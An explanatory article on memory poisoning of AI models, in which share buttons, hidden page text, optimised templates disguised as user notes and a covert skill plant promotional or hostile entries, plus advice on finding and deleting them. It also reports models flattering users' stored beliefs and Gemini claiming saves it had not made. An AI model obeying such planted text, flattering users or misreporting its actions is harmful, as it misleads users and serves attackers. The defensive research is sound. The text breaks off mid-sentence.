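The most relevant class of attack for a company like Norvale is probably the plausible fact, such as a statement that accountants normally choose Norvale. This hardly ever worked from start to finish on OpenClaw, but it worked about a quarter of the time on HERMES. It is also harder to catch, because the prompt-injection filters in the study detected fewer of the attacks that contain no command. Biased recommendations were one of the benchmark's six goals, but the results are broken down by class, not goal, so there is no separate figure for promotion.

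The study has two important limits. It used only one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing, the agent was given the material instead of fetching it. The material came as a block of text with a label and a warning to treat it as untrusted, which real web pages don't carry.

### Storing an instruction without following it

An assistant that ignores a hidden instruction may still store it in memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to the result of a single tool call, during the first in a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. They compared five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. Four of the systems stored at least part of the untuned instruction in 98% or 99% of runs, but the agent carried out the instruction during that first task in only 21% to 25% of runs.

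These memory systems process a record of the whole session, including what the tools returned, so the memory writer will copy the hostile text even if the agent does its job properly. Mem0 was the exception, with an injection rate of 61%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it lost some of the instructions because it uses a model to extract separate facts from each session.

These injection rates are much higher than those in MPBench, partly because Yang and colleagues counted fragments of the instruction as well as complete versions. Despite the high rates, the instruction affected only 8% to 21% of later tasks. Still, the result suggests that an assistant may store an order in memory even if it ignores that order in its current answer. This weakens the argument that assistants are protected because newer models are better at ignoring orders in web pages.

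### Opinions in comments and an instruction in an add-on

Most of the attacks so far share a practical weakness because their text contains an order, which a filter can look for. Seo and colleagues found a way to remove this weakness. They distinguish the bias path, through which an opinion reaches the agent, from the instruction path, through which the agent is told to save it. In Norvale's white text the two paths are the same, so one filter can inspect both the praise for Norvale and the request to remember it.

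Seo and colleagues put the opinion in social media comments and the instruction to save it in a skill, an add-on that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. A comment in a discussion of another subject might turn to a brand and recommend it in the first person, with no request. The skill summarised trending posts every day, as advertised, but it also saved the attacker's comments to memory, each with a note on the questions it was relevant to. It recognised these comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of synonyms, so the skill itself did not mention any brand or opinion.

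To test this with OpenClaw, the team rebuilt Reddit discussions on a private social network and added 7,000 comments of its own. The team asked the agent to recommend one of two brands, or to give its view on celebrity rumours, policies and politicians. With six smaller models, an average of 98% of answers matched the planted opinion, compared with 18% when the memory was clean. With GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 42% to 91% overall, and from 39% to 98% for brand recommendations alone.

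The planted opinions also affected what the agent wrote for the user. When the user expressed no view, at least 93% of the emails that GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 drafted leaned towards the planted opinion. GPT-5.5 was more resistant when it summarised other people's emails.

The model resisted planted claims better when it already knew the facts. Seo and colleagues planted support for conspiracy claims about well-known historical events, and the model went along with 28% of them. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, the rate rose to 63%. A small software company is more like the invented names, since a model knows little about it that could contradict a planted entry.

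However, almost all of this effect depended on the skill. The team repeated the test on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the hidden pattern or the notes on relevance, so that the agent summarised the planted comments with all the others. Between 3% and 22% of answers then matched the planted opinion, which in three of the four subject areas was lower than with a clean memory. Posting comments for an honest summariser to pick up therefore had no measurable effect in this test, and the attacker also had to get the user to install the skill.

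The skill passed all eight security scanners in the study, as well as the automatic audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, because saving parts of a summary is normal for such a skill. A filter based on a language model flagged only 7 of the 7,000 comments, but it flagged every one when the team added an explicit instruction to save the opinion. After the team reported the problem, an automated review on OpenClaw's issue tracker indicated that the development version already labelled such entries as untrusted, but this change had not reached the release in question by August 2026.

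People can also bring in hostile instructions by copying an agent's memory files from elsewhere. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of these files, points out that users sometimes get them from places like online forums.

In a smaller test with no attacker, Seo and colleagues collected 30 real Reddit discussions in each of the four subject areas, had the agent save a summary of each one, and then asked about its topic. The share of answers that leaned a certain way was 45% with an empty memory, 55% after a summary of all the comments, and 73% when the agent saved only comments on one side. The 10-point difference between the first two figures is small for 120 discussions, and the results vary widely between subjects. On celebrity rumours, the summary of all the comments made the answers lean less than an empty memory did. Still, the test suggests that selecting what goes into memory matters more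 than what the agent happens to read.

### Notes that websites write for AI readers

Marketers have also written text for assistants to find on a page. Yesilyurt's second CiteMET post, for example, includes notes for AI systems. The basic version, called an "AI Learning Note", states what the article is about and includes a request for AI systems to cite the site as "a primary source" when they discuss related topics. A longer version, headed "For AI Systems", lists the brand's areas of expertise and the kinds of questions an assistant should use it for. Yesilyurt argues that these notes are structured data rather than spam, much like the short page descriptions that websites have long written for Google.

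The comparison is only partly right, because a page description just describes the page for a search engine, while the AI Learning Note also contains instructions for an assistant to follow in other conversations. The memory request behind a CiteMET button has the same aim, but the note doesn't contain the word "remember", and people can see it if they scroll to the end of the article. It would most likely enter memory through what Dash and colleagues call the system prompt channel, if a model treated the site's expertise as worth saving.

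Yesilyurt tested whether assistants follow instructions on a page by asking Perplexity and ChatGPT to fetch one whose title began "Hey LLM, Execute This". Yesilyurt reports that this worked on Perplexity but not on ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT may never have read the instructions, because it looked in a search index and found a different test page that Yesilyurt had made earlier. The result is therefore little evidence that ChatGPT resists such text.

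The test also checked only whether an assistant would act on a page's instructions in the same chat, after the user had asked it to visit that page. Yesilyurt published no test of whether an AI Learning Note leads any assistant to save an entry to memory, or to cite the site more often in later conversations.

### How common such instructions are on public pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand.

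The real cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and requests to add useful context to a summary. Some sites tried to get assistants to promote their business over others, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google lists promotion separately from that category, so the rise doesn't show that promotional injections became more common. Google gave no absolute numbers, and the archive leaves out most social media.

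For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Site operators had written about 80% of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. This fits the pattern of the AI buttons, where the companies promoting themselves also owned the pages.

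Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. About a tenth tried to improve someone's reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a good review. Of the total, 542 tried to force citations, nearly all from one website, which called itself "the authoritative source" on 540 pages. So outright demands to be cited were very rare on the public web in late 2025.

Both searches probably missed more polite text. Khodayari and colleagues looked for phrases typical of attacks, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and an AI Learning Note contains no such phrases. Neither study has a separate category for requests to save something to memory.

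Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections they found by having 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the article. These figures measure only whether a model followed the instructions while summarising. The MemoryDojo results show that a memory system can store an instruction the model has just ignored, so a larger share of these pages could leave an entry in memory.

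## How a stored entry lasts and changes later answers

An instruction hidden in a web page has to work only once, because the assistant can retrieve the stored entry in many later conversations. In an example from *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposal for a safer memory system, a user, Alice, asks for a summary of a review of password managers. A hidden line in the review leads the assistant to store that Alice's team has approved a product called LockNest, and three weeks later the assistant recommends LockNest for the team. Although the review was a reasonable source for the reviewer's opinion, it was not evidence of what Alice's team had decided.

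Alice may ask about passwords several more times, and the entry can affect each answer. If a user has n later conversations on an entry's subject, the expected number that it changes is

N = i × n × r × u

Here i is the injection rate, r is the retrieval rate and u is the usage rate. The attacker only has to get the entry stored once, but the number of related conversations, n, keeps growing for as long as the entry stays in memory. An entry that changes only 5% of related conversations (r × u = 0.05) will change one, on average, over 20 such conversations.

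### What brings an entry back

When a memory system returns only some entries, its selection depends mostly on how closely each entry relates to the new question. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this with 200 planted entries about a user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. They followed each entry with a new conversation of three to six turns. Half of these conversations were on a related subject and half on an unrelated one. When a small language model chose the entries, it returned the planted one in 90% to 95% of related conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. The ranges cover the six assistant models in the study.

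Similarity search was less selective, because it returns a fixed number of entries even if none is relevant. In this test, each memory held 40 to 60 entries. When the search returned the closest 15, they included the planted entry in 97% to 99% of related conversations and 34% to 44% of unrelated ones. An entry picked at random would have come back about 25% to 38% of the time, so the planted entry probably appeared in most of those unrelated conversations because the search returned so many entries. When the search returned only five, the planted entry appeared in 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations and still in at least 90% of related ones.

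Similarity search returned entries that tell an agent how to do its work far more often, in at least 98% of unrelated tasks even when it returned only five results. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to similar language, since requests to agents and instructions for agents both tend to be about files, reports and finished work. A rule about preparing documents can therefore come up in many more tasks than a preference for a brand of drink.

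To make its entries easier to retrieve, the team generated up to 100 rewordings of each and rejected any that changed the meaning. The selected versions often included more terms related to the subject. One praised a brand of stand mixer and also mentioned baking, dough and whipping, which brings it closer to ordinary cooking questions. An entry that only calls Norvale a trusted source on invoicing matches fewer questions.

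Assistants also merge and summarise old entries, which can make a planted one more persuasive. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that when a model condenses a tentative remark in memory, it can drop both the source and the hedge, so that "this person might be an administrator" becomes "this person is an administrator". The list of numbers used for similarity search still reflected the hedge, so the hedge was lost in the rewriting, not in the search.

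In the study, losing a claim's hedge mattered more than losing its source. Agents acted on a false claim about 80% of the time whether it stood alone, named a user as its source or cited a forged authority. One round of summarising could turn the memory entry "Norvale's blog calls Norvale trustworthy" into "Norvale is trustworthy". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) is a benchmark for a closely related error, in which the memory writer records a third party's statement as a fact about the user.

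### From a document to a changed answer

The largest test of the whole process is the May 2026 study by Pulipaka and colleagues. Each of its 700 test cases pairs a document with a goal, which is the entry the attacker wants in memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal cases, emails and computer code. In 500 cases the goal concerned the assistant's behaviour, such as a false preference, belief or personal fact, and in the other 200 it was an instruction for an agent. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and a judge model then checked whether the memory contained an entry with the attacker's meaning.

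The attack text was a template that could be filled with any goal and placed in any document. One model proposed versions of the template, a smaller model processed documents that contained them, and a critic model explained the failures so that the next version could avoid them. About 200 rounds produced 30 promising candidates. The team ranked these on two Claude models and kept the best one, which was written to look like a note from the user. For comparison, they tested a simpler published attack that places the goal inside an invented user review at the end of the document.

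The table shows the results for behaviour goals when the assistant's own model writes the memory. The retrieval and usage rates are for related conversations, with a separate model selecting the entries.

| Model | Injection rate, planted review | Injection rate, optimised text | Retrieval rate | Usage rate | Optimised injection × retrieval × usage | Measured from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
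| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 66% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 67% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 78% | Not reported |

The two GPT models almost always stored the optimised text but almost never the planted review. They were the least likely to use an entry once it was in the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to store an entry, but once one was in the context, it used it in 69% of related conversations. In unrelated conversations, all six models used the entry between 0% and 6% of the time. These rates were measured without added defences, some of which brought storage close to zero.

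When a model didn't store the entry, the user usually got no warning. Claude openly refused the hidden request in 42% of such cases, sometimes explaining that the document seemed to contain a prompt injection. The other models did so in fewer than 5% and mostly just answered the question.

**With a separate manager.** Injection rates were mostly lower when a separate program, the manager, wrote the memory, ranging from 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86% for DeepSeek. The manager in this test received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the planted text first had to get into the reply. When five models were each used as the manager on the same 420 conversations, the share of conversations that produced the planted entry ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The main results used the Gemini model, so they are near the high end of what this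 design would produce.

**A worked example.** For GPT-5.5 and the optimised text, the three rates multiply to

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

About half of all attempts would therefore change the answer to one related question. Once the entry is in memory, the injection rate no longer matters, and the chance that the entry affects any given related conversation is 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50. A user who has 20 such conversations can expect the entry to influence about 10 of them. The expected number for conversations on unrelated subjects is zero, because GPT-5.5 never used the entry there.

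The figure of 10 is an average over many entries. Some may resemble the context the model tends to use and affect nearly every related answer, while others have almost no effect. The usage rate also includes mild influence, because it counts every conversation the judge scored above 1 on a scale from 1 (no influence) to 4. Of the 54 influenced conversations with GPT-5.5, 37 scored 3 or 4, meaning the entry changed the substance of the answer. Counting only those lowers the expected number from about 10 to about 7.

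Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual entries from the document to the later answer. For GPT-5.5, 58% of these attempts succeeded when a separate model selected the entries, and 54% succeeded when all entries went into the context. Both rates are somewhat above the calculated 50%, but the difference for this one model could be chance. Each rate comes from only 100 cases, so the margin of error for usage is about 10 percentage points.

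Still, the measured rate is higher than the product for all five models with both figures. One reason may be that the complete runs and the separate tests used different memory entries. The complete runs kept whatever the attack had left in memory. For the separate tests, the team asked each model directly to save the goal and used the resulting wording, or another model's wording if it refused. Multiplying averages also ignores any link between the stages. For example, Claude may be more likely to use the kinds of entries that it will store.

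### Commercial entries and live products

Of the 500 behaviour goals, 211 were commercial, meaning they praised a product or attacked a competitor. Commercial goals had the highest injection rate of the three types for four of the six models, and were within about a percentage point of the highest for the other two. The differences were small. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 28.8% for commercial goals, 28.5% for political ones and 27.7% for invented personal facts. The published rates combine results from several attacks and defences, so they are useful for ranking the goals but not for estimating how often a promotional entry would be stored.

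Entries that promoted a product or brand influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, more than any other kind of entry, while attacks on competitors influenced 34%. Promotion influenced 34% of conversations with GPT-5.5 and 51% with both Gemini and DeepSeek. These rates include unrelated conversations, which the entries almost never influenced, so promotion must have influenced a considerably larger share of the related ones. In the conversations it influenced, the assistant often recommended the brand without being asked.

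Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 25 documents on each of four assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted entry in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not save memories, or that it had saved one when no new entry was visible.

For the website tests, the team chose documents whose attacks had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. Claude's score of 24 out of 25 therefore means that the laboratory version resembled the real product closely enough for successful attacks to carry over, not that Claude stores 96% of such entries. The tests also stopped once the entry was in memory, and did not check whether it was later retrieved or changed an answer. Since then, OpenAI has rolled out a rebuilt memory system, and Anthropic has described a new design.

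The product around a model can affect the injection rate as much as the model does. In another test, the team ran GPT-5.5 in imitations of three companies' products, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. GPT-5.5 stored the planted entry in 97% of cases in the ChatGPT-style version, 3% in the Claude-style version and 1% in the Gemini-style version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 36% of cases in the Claude-style version and 77% in the ChatGPT-style version. An update to a product's instructions could therefore greatly change the injection rate even if the model stayed the same.

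### Why these figures say little about share buttons

The worked example probably overstates the effect of Norvale's button, and fewer than half of the people who click it are likely to get biased answers about invoicing software. The 99.8% injection rate came from text the team had refined through many rounds of failure, while Norvale's marketing department has probably copied a template and tested it once or twice, if at all.

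With the planted review in place of the optimised text, the same calculation gives 0.042 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.02 for GPT-5.5, or about one attempt in 50, and 0.79 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64 for DeepSeek. Both figures assume that once the entry is in memory, it works as well as the ones in the main test.

Small changes in wording greatly affected storage. Pulipaka and colleagues compared 20 versions of their template on GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 cases for each version. The table shows the average injection rate for each style of request.

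| Style of request | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save to memory | 98% | 96% | 24% |
| Urgent command | 98% | 94% | 14% |
| Conversational request to remember | 73% | 57% | 23% |
| Very short note | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Indirect hint | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Most of the prompts that Microsoft found in share buttons used the word "remember", so they are closest to the middle row. Yesilyurt's notes for AI readers contain no request to save anything and are more like the hint in the last row.

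However, all of this text was in a document, and the optimised text had to be disguised as a note from the user. A button puts its request in the user's own message, so it needs no disguise and could be more effective than the same words on a page. But in several assistants the user has to press send, and filters may recognise phrases that hundreds of websites share.

The content of the entry also differs. Most of the goals in the study described the user, for example as someone who prefers a certain brand, whereas a share button usually asks the assistant to remember something about a website. Memory writers look mainly for facts about the user, so they may be less likely to keep a company's description of itself.

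### How entries spread and fade

An agent can copy a planted instruction into new memory entries as it works. Suppose the instruction is to send a copy of every invoice to a certain address. The agent retrieves the instruction and follows it, and the memory system then saves a record of the task, including the extra step. The next time the agent handles an invoice, it may find both the original instruction and a record that makes the extra step look like normal practice. Someone who deletes the original could easily miss the record.

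Yang and colleagues measured this in MemoryDojo, their November 2026 benchmark of 155 series of tasks. The five memory systems behaved very differently after storing the hostile instruction. The table covers series of tasks in a single domain, such as banking or travel. "Tuned" text is text that another model refined for that memory system.

| Memory system | How it stores information | Later tasks in which the instruction came back, untuned | Later tasks it affected, untuned | Later tasks it affected, tuned | Returns that included a new copy, untuned | Returns that included a new copy, tuned |
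|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% | 21% | 44% | 40% | 63% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts and relations | 33% | 8% | 9% | 18% | 37% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that stays in the context | 65% | 15% | 46% | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | Separate facts | 57% | 8% | 21% | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 86% | 20% | 30% | 38% | 52% |

An instruction can be stored in memory and still have little effect. In one banking example, Graphiti saved the hostile text word for word, but its search returned short statements about people and things, which did not include that text. A-MEM instead searches notes on whole sessions, so it retrieved the instruction in most later tasks.

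The instruction spread more often when the text was tuned. Averaged over the five systems, the share of returns that included a new copy rose from 28% to 50%. With Letta, tuning barely changed how often the instruction came back, but the share of those tasks in which the agent obeyed it rose from 24% to 64%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories may make an instruction look like an established requirement. Tuning may instead have produced more convincing text, which the agent obeyed more often and therefore recorded more often. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

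In longer series of up to 60 tasks from mixed domains, the instruction affected a smaller share of tasks after the first ten in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta's core memory goes into every session.

Existing memories also weakened the planted instruction. When the agents started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, roughly 500 messages, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Letta, the share of tasks in which the instruction reappeared fell from 56% to 8%, and it affected none of the later tasks. A new account may be easier to influence than one with a long history because a planted entry has less to compete with.

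Although Memora's rate per task was only 5.3%, the agent carried out the hostile instruction at least once in 45% of the series. An attacker who wants to steal one document may need only one success. For a company like Norvale, which wants a steady advantage in recommendations, the rate per conversation is the better measure. All of these tests used clear instructions to take an action. A preferred source might spread less, because the agent would not necessarily record it as a step in its work.

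### When a model acts on an entry

A model might not use an entry even when it is in the context. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* with rules that users had mentioned in passing. In one of their 20 scenarios, a user in a meeting about a past failure remarks that every public part of a web service must limit how many requests it accepts. In a later session, the user asks for a new password-reset function without mentioning the rule. The assistant passes only if it applies the limit to that function.

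The memory system found the right conversation in all 20 scenarios, but the model applied the rule in only 35% of them. In almost all the failures, the user's exact words were in the model's context, as one remark among many in a long record.

Liu and colleagues then added a step that picked out standing instructions from the retrieved material and put them in a labelled block at the top. In a fresh run, the share of scenarios in which the model followed the rule rose from 52.6% to 94.7%. A general summary in the same place lowered it to 40%, so the improvement did not come merely from an extra summary. In a harder version with similar, competing topics, the labelled block raised the rate from 42% to 79%, but the general summary also raised it, to 67%.

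This test was small and used the users' own rules, not planted ones. It is relevant because many assistants present memory in much the same way. They save short, separate statements and put them near the top of the context as things to know about the user. A request to remember Norvale as a trusted source can therefore move from the middle of a web page, where the model might overlook it, to a place where models are more likely to follow it.

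Models can also use an entry when they shouldn't. The Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's dog picture was a mild example. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with entries that no attacker had planted. In 200 cases, the memory contained personal details irrelevant to the question, such as facts about education when the question was about health. These details distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. In another 200 cases, the question had an objective answer, but the memory contained the user's beliefs or identity. The median model adjusted its answer to suit the user in 97% of these cases.

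These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the team used a search program that kept altering memories and questions until several models failed, and then retained the cases that also made other models fail. The study of planted entries used ordinary conversations for its unrelated questions and found an influence in at most 6% of them. That figure is probably closer to what a user would see, although the two studies also used different entries and judges.

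The result about beliefs is more worrying for planted entries. Suppose an entry states that the user considers Norvale the most reliable name in invoicing, and the user asks which product makes the fewest errors. Even if the question has a factual answer, the model may instead agree with what appears to be the user's opinion. Ignoring all memory would avoid this but make memory useless. *PersistBench* therefore includes 100 cases in which a good answer depends on the stored details. Performance on these was only weakly related to the failure rates, which suggests that a model can learn to leave out irrelevant entries without becoming much worse at using helpful ones.

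### Whether a "trusted source" entry changes citations

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether a memory entry that calls a website a trusted source changes what an assistant cites or recommends. Microsoft's demonstration with productivityhub ended when the site appeared in the list of saved memories. The evidence on brands is much better, but it comes from entries that stated a preference or an opinion about a product, which is a different kind of claim from calling a site a good source.

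The nearest experiment put the instruction in the system prompt, not in memory. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union using Google's Gemini models, which ran their own web searches. The researchers compared a prompt that listed trusted domains with one that did not. The list was a preference, so the models could still cite other sites. It raised the listed domains' share of citations from 12% to 21%.

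Einarsson and colleagues take this as a sign that such instructions are weak, since 79% of citations still went elsewhere. A marketer might see it differently, because the listed sites received about three quarters more citations. Both readings are fair, but neither applies directly to a share button. The list came from the service's developers, and a model normally gives their instructions more weight than a saved note. The list also contained many reputable domains, so a relevant page from at least one of them was likely to turn up, whereas a single small company can gain only when it has published something on the question.

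A "trusted source" entry could influence a citation in at least two ways. ChatGPT can use memory when it writes its search queries, so it might add Norvale's name to the search and get more of Norvale's pages. It might also cite Norvale's page over other results when it would have found them all anyway. The Icelandic experiment measured only the final share of citations, so it can't show which of these happened.

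An entry could also change an answer without adding a citation. The assistant might adopt Norvale's list of features that good invoicing software should have and compare all products by that list. Counting links would not detect this, so testers would have to ask the same questions on otherwise identical accounts, with and without the entry, and compare the recommendations as well as the sources.

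### From a trusted site to its comment section

A stored entry usually covers a whole company or domain, so Microsoft is concerned that the trust may extend to visitors' comments. Suppose an assistant has stored Norvale's domain as an authority on invoicing. The user asks about a competing product, and the assistant opens an article on Norvale's blog. A visitor has commented below it that the competitor's software loses invoices. The assistant receives the article and the comment from the same address, often as one piece of text. The memory entry doesn't limit the trust to Norvale's own writing, so the model may give the comment the same weight as the article.

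The comment could also contain a hidden instruction, such as a request to remember another company. An entry planted by a marketer would then help a stranger plant a second one.

The label "trusted" may not add much at this point. In *Manufactured Confidence*, agents believed a false claim about as often when it cited no authority as when it cited one. If models treat web comments similarly, a confident comment would be persuasive even without the entry in memory. The entry could still do harm by making the assistant visit Norvale's site more often, where it would read more visitor comments.

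Receiving a page with its structure could also help a model distinguish a comment from the article. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, that structure made models less likely to follow injections. Few of the injections they found were in comments, but comments would become more attractive to spammers if many assistants stored the same sites as authorities, because one comment on such a site could then reach all of those assistants' users.

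## How to find and remove planted entries

If someone clicked Norvale's button months ago, the resulting entry may be in several places: the list of saved memories, the assistant's summary of past chats, and the old chat itself. Deleting one copy can leave the others in use. The steps below start with the places that are easiest to read.

1. Open the assistant's memory settings and read every saved entry. Look for companies, products and websites, and for words such as "trusted", "authoritative" or "always". Copy anything suspicious before changing it.
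2. Read the custom instructions, then the instructions and files in each project. For an agent, also open its memory files.
3. Check what the assistant draws from past chats. Read its summary, if it has one, and search the chat history for the company's name.
4. Delete the entries that the user did not ask for and does not want, including reworded copies.
5. Delete the conversation that each entry came from, along with any stored file that still contains the instruction.
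6. Start a new chat and ask an ordinary question on the subject without naming the company. Ask again a few days later, because some deletions take time.

The content of a memory entry is a better guide to whether it was planted than whether the user remembers creating it. Microsoft advises users to remove memories they don't remember creating, but following this literally would empty most accounts, because assistants save so much without being asked. A note that the user lives in Leeds is harmless even if nobody requested it, but a note that the user prefers a supplier they have never used should be deleted. A mistaken deletion is usually easy to fix, since the user can tell the assistant the same fact again.

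Rules that leave things out are harder to spot. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to bring only peer-reviewed work and then forgetting the instruction. For months the tool dropped useful preprints and white papers without showing an error. Colleagues kept emailing papers it should have found, and eventually Illingworth read the memory file. Illingworth had given the instruction, but a planted entry against one of Norvale's competitors could go unnoticed in the same way, because the competitor would stop appearing in answers.

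Users who have more than one assistant should check them all. Claude and Gemini can both import memories from other AI services, so a planted entry can move to a new assistant along with the user's real preferences.

### Asking the assistant what it remembers

The quickest check is to ask the assistant "What do you remember about me?" This can reveal a planted entry, but an entry may still be in memory even if the reply doesn't mention it. If the system retrieves only entries related to the question, a question this general may miss a note about invoicing software. Asking which invoicing suppliers the user prefers is more likely to find it.

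Even a specific question relies on the model's own report of what it has stored. Illingworth writes that asking the tool to state its rules would not have found the forgotten line. In *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in coding agents, seven of the 12 developers interviewed had asked their agent to repeat what it remembered, but they had no independent way to check whether the reply was complete.

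Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are worth opening, and a reply that mentions a stored preference may point to a planted entry. But the assistant can give a sensible list of Norvale's features without mentioning the entry that made it consider Norvale.

### What each product lets users see and change

The table covers August to November 2026, except for the work version of Copilot, for which it lists the controls Microsoft described in February. Menus vary by plan and region. Gemini's menu names have also changed, so the same saved information may appear under "Personal context", "Saved info" or "Instructions for Gemini".

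| Assistant | Where to look | What users can edit or delete | What they can switch off | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October) | Settings > Personalization > Memory | The summary or saved memories, chats, library files | All memory; on some accounts, chat history separately; personalisation in a temporary chat | Details left out of the summary; some influences on an answer |
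| Claude (November) | Settings > Your Claude > Manage, or Settings > Memory | Every listed topic; chats | Memory, for one chat or all; searches of past chats | Entries while their organisation has memory off |
| Gemini (August) | Settings & help, then the saved information and Activity pages | Saved information; chats, except in work and school accounts | Use of past chats; saved information; all personalisation in one chat, where available | A readable list of what Gemini has inferred from past chats |
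| Copilot, work (February) | Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories | Individual saved memories | Saved memories | Not established for details inferred from chats |
| Copilot, personal; Perplexity; Grok | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Claude's list is the easiest to audit because Anthropic says it contains everything Claude remembers. Jarin and colleagues found that visible memory was incomplete, but their finding predates Anthropic's announcement of this design.

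OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details. Some answers have a "Sources" list that can lead to the chat or saved memory behind them, but this list may also be incomplete. Gemini can put the label "Your saved info" under an answer that used saved information, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. The label is therefore a reason to look further, but an answer without it may still have used saved information.

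According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, people with a work or school account can't delete their chats, so they would need an administrator's help to complete the procedure.

### Why a deleted entry can come back

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting either one leaves the other. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore tells users to delete both. Claude also keeps a topic in its memory after the user deletes the chat that produced it. If the user deletes the topic but keeps the chat, Claude can still find the old text on plans that let it search past chats.

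Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it. But saved instructions stay until the user deletes them. If Gemini took the information from a connected app, deleting the source, such as an email in Gmail, may not affect its answers for days.

Correcting the assistant in conversation is less reliable than deleting an entry. A technology writer tested this informally by mentioning the same false favourite author to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini during a chat about a trip. All three named that author when asked in a new chat. After the writer corrected each assistant once, Gemini stopped giving the false answer, but ChatGPT and Claude repeated it in another new chat.

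After several blunt corrections, ChatGPT and Claude both said they had no favourite author on record. Claude's memory now contained a line saying that the planted author was not the writer's favourite. ChatGPT's summary still contained the original falsehood, and its correct answers had come from the recent chats containing the corrections. When the writer deleted those chats, ChatGPT named the planted author again. The summary changed only after further corrections in several separate chats.

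This case involved one person and one false fact, so it can't show how often corrections fail. It does show why users should delete the entry before the chats. A user who deletes the chats first may remove the corrections and leave the false entry in place. Deleting the entry also avoids a problem suggested by Claude's rewritten line. A note that Norvale is *not* a preferred supplier still contains Norvale's name, and the assistant might retrieve it for any question about invoicing.

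Some settings that seem to remove memories leave the underlying information in place. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to something but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off keeps past chats, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. Claude's "Pause memory" also keeps every entry. "Reset memory" deletes them all, including project memories, and the user can't undo it.

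Projects need a separate check because, in the current version of Claude, an entry saved in a project can also reach chats outside it. A planted preference may therefore come from a project the user hasn't opened for months. The user can prevent this by turning off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

### Comparing answers with memory on and off

A user can also test whether memory is changing the answers, even if they can't see every entry. They ask the same question in several new chats, half with memory on and half with it off, and count how often a particular company comes first in each half. A suitable question for Norvale would be "Which invoicing software should a small design studio use?", because it is on the subject of the suspected entry but doesn't mention the company.

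Comparing one answer with memory on to one with memory off isn't enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Norvale comes first in 20% of answers whether memory is on or off. Then 16% of pairs would still show Norvale first only with memory on (0.20 × 0.80), which would look like evidence of a planted entry. If memory raised the rate to 65%, only 52% of pairs would show that pattern (0.65 × 0.80).

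Now suppose that the user runs 20 chats of each kind, and Norvale comes first in 13 with memory on and 4 with it off. The difference is

13/20 − 4/20 = 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45

or 45 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if the user repeated the whole test, is

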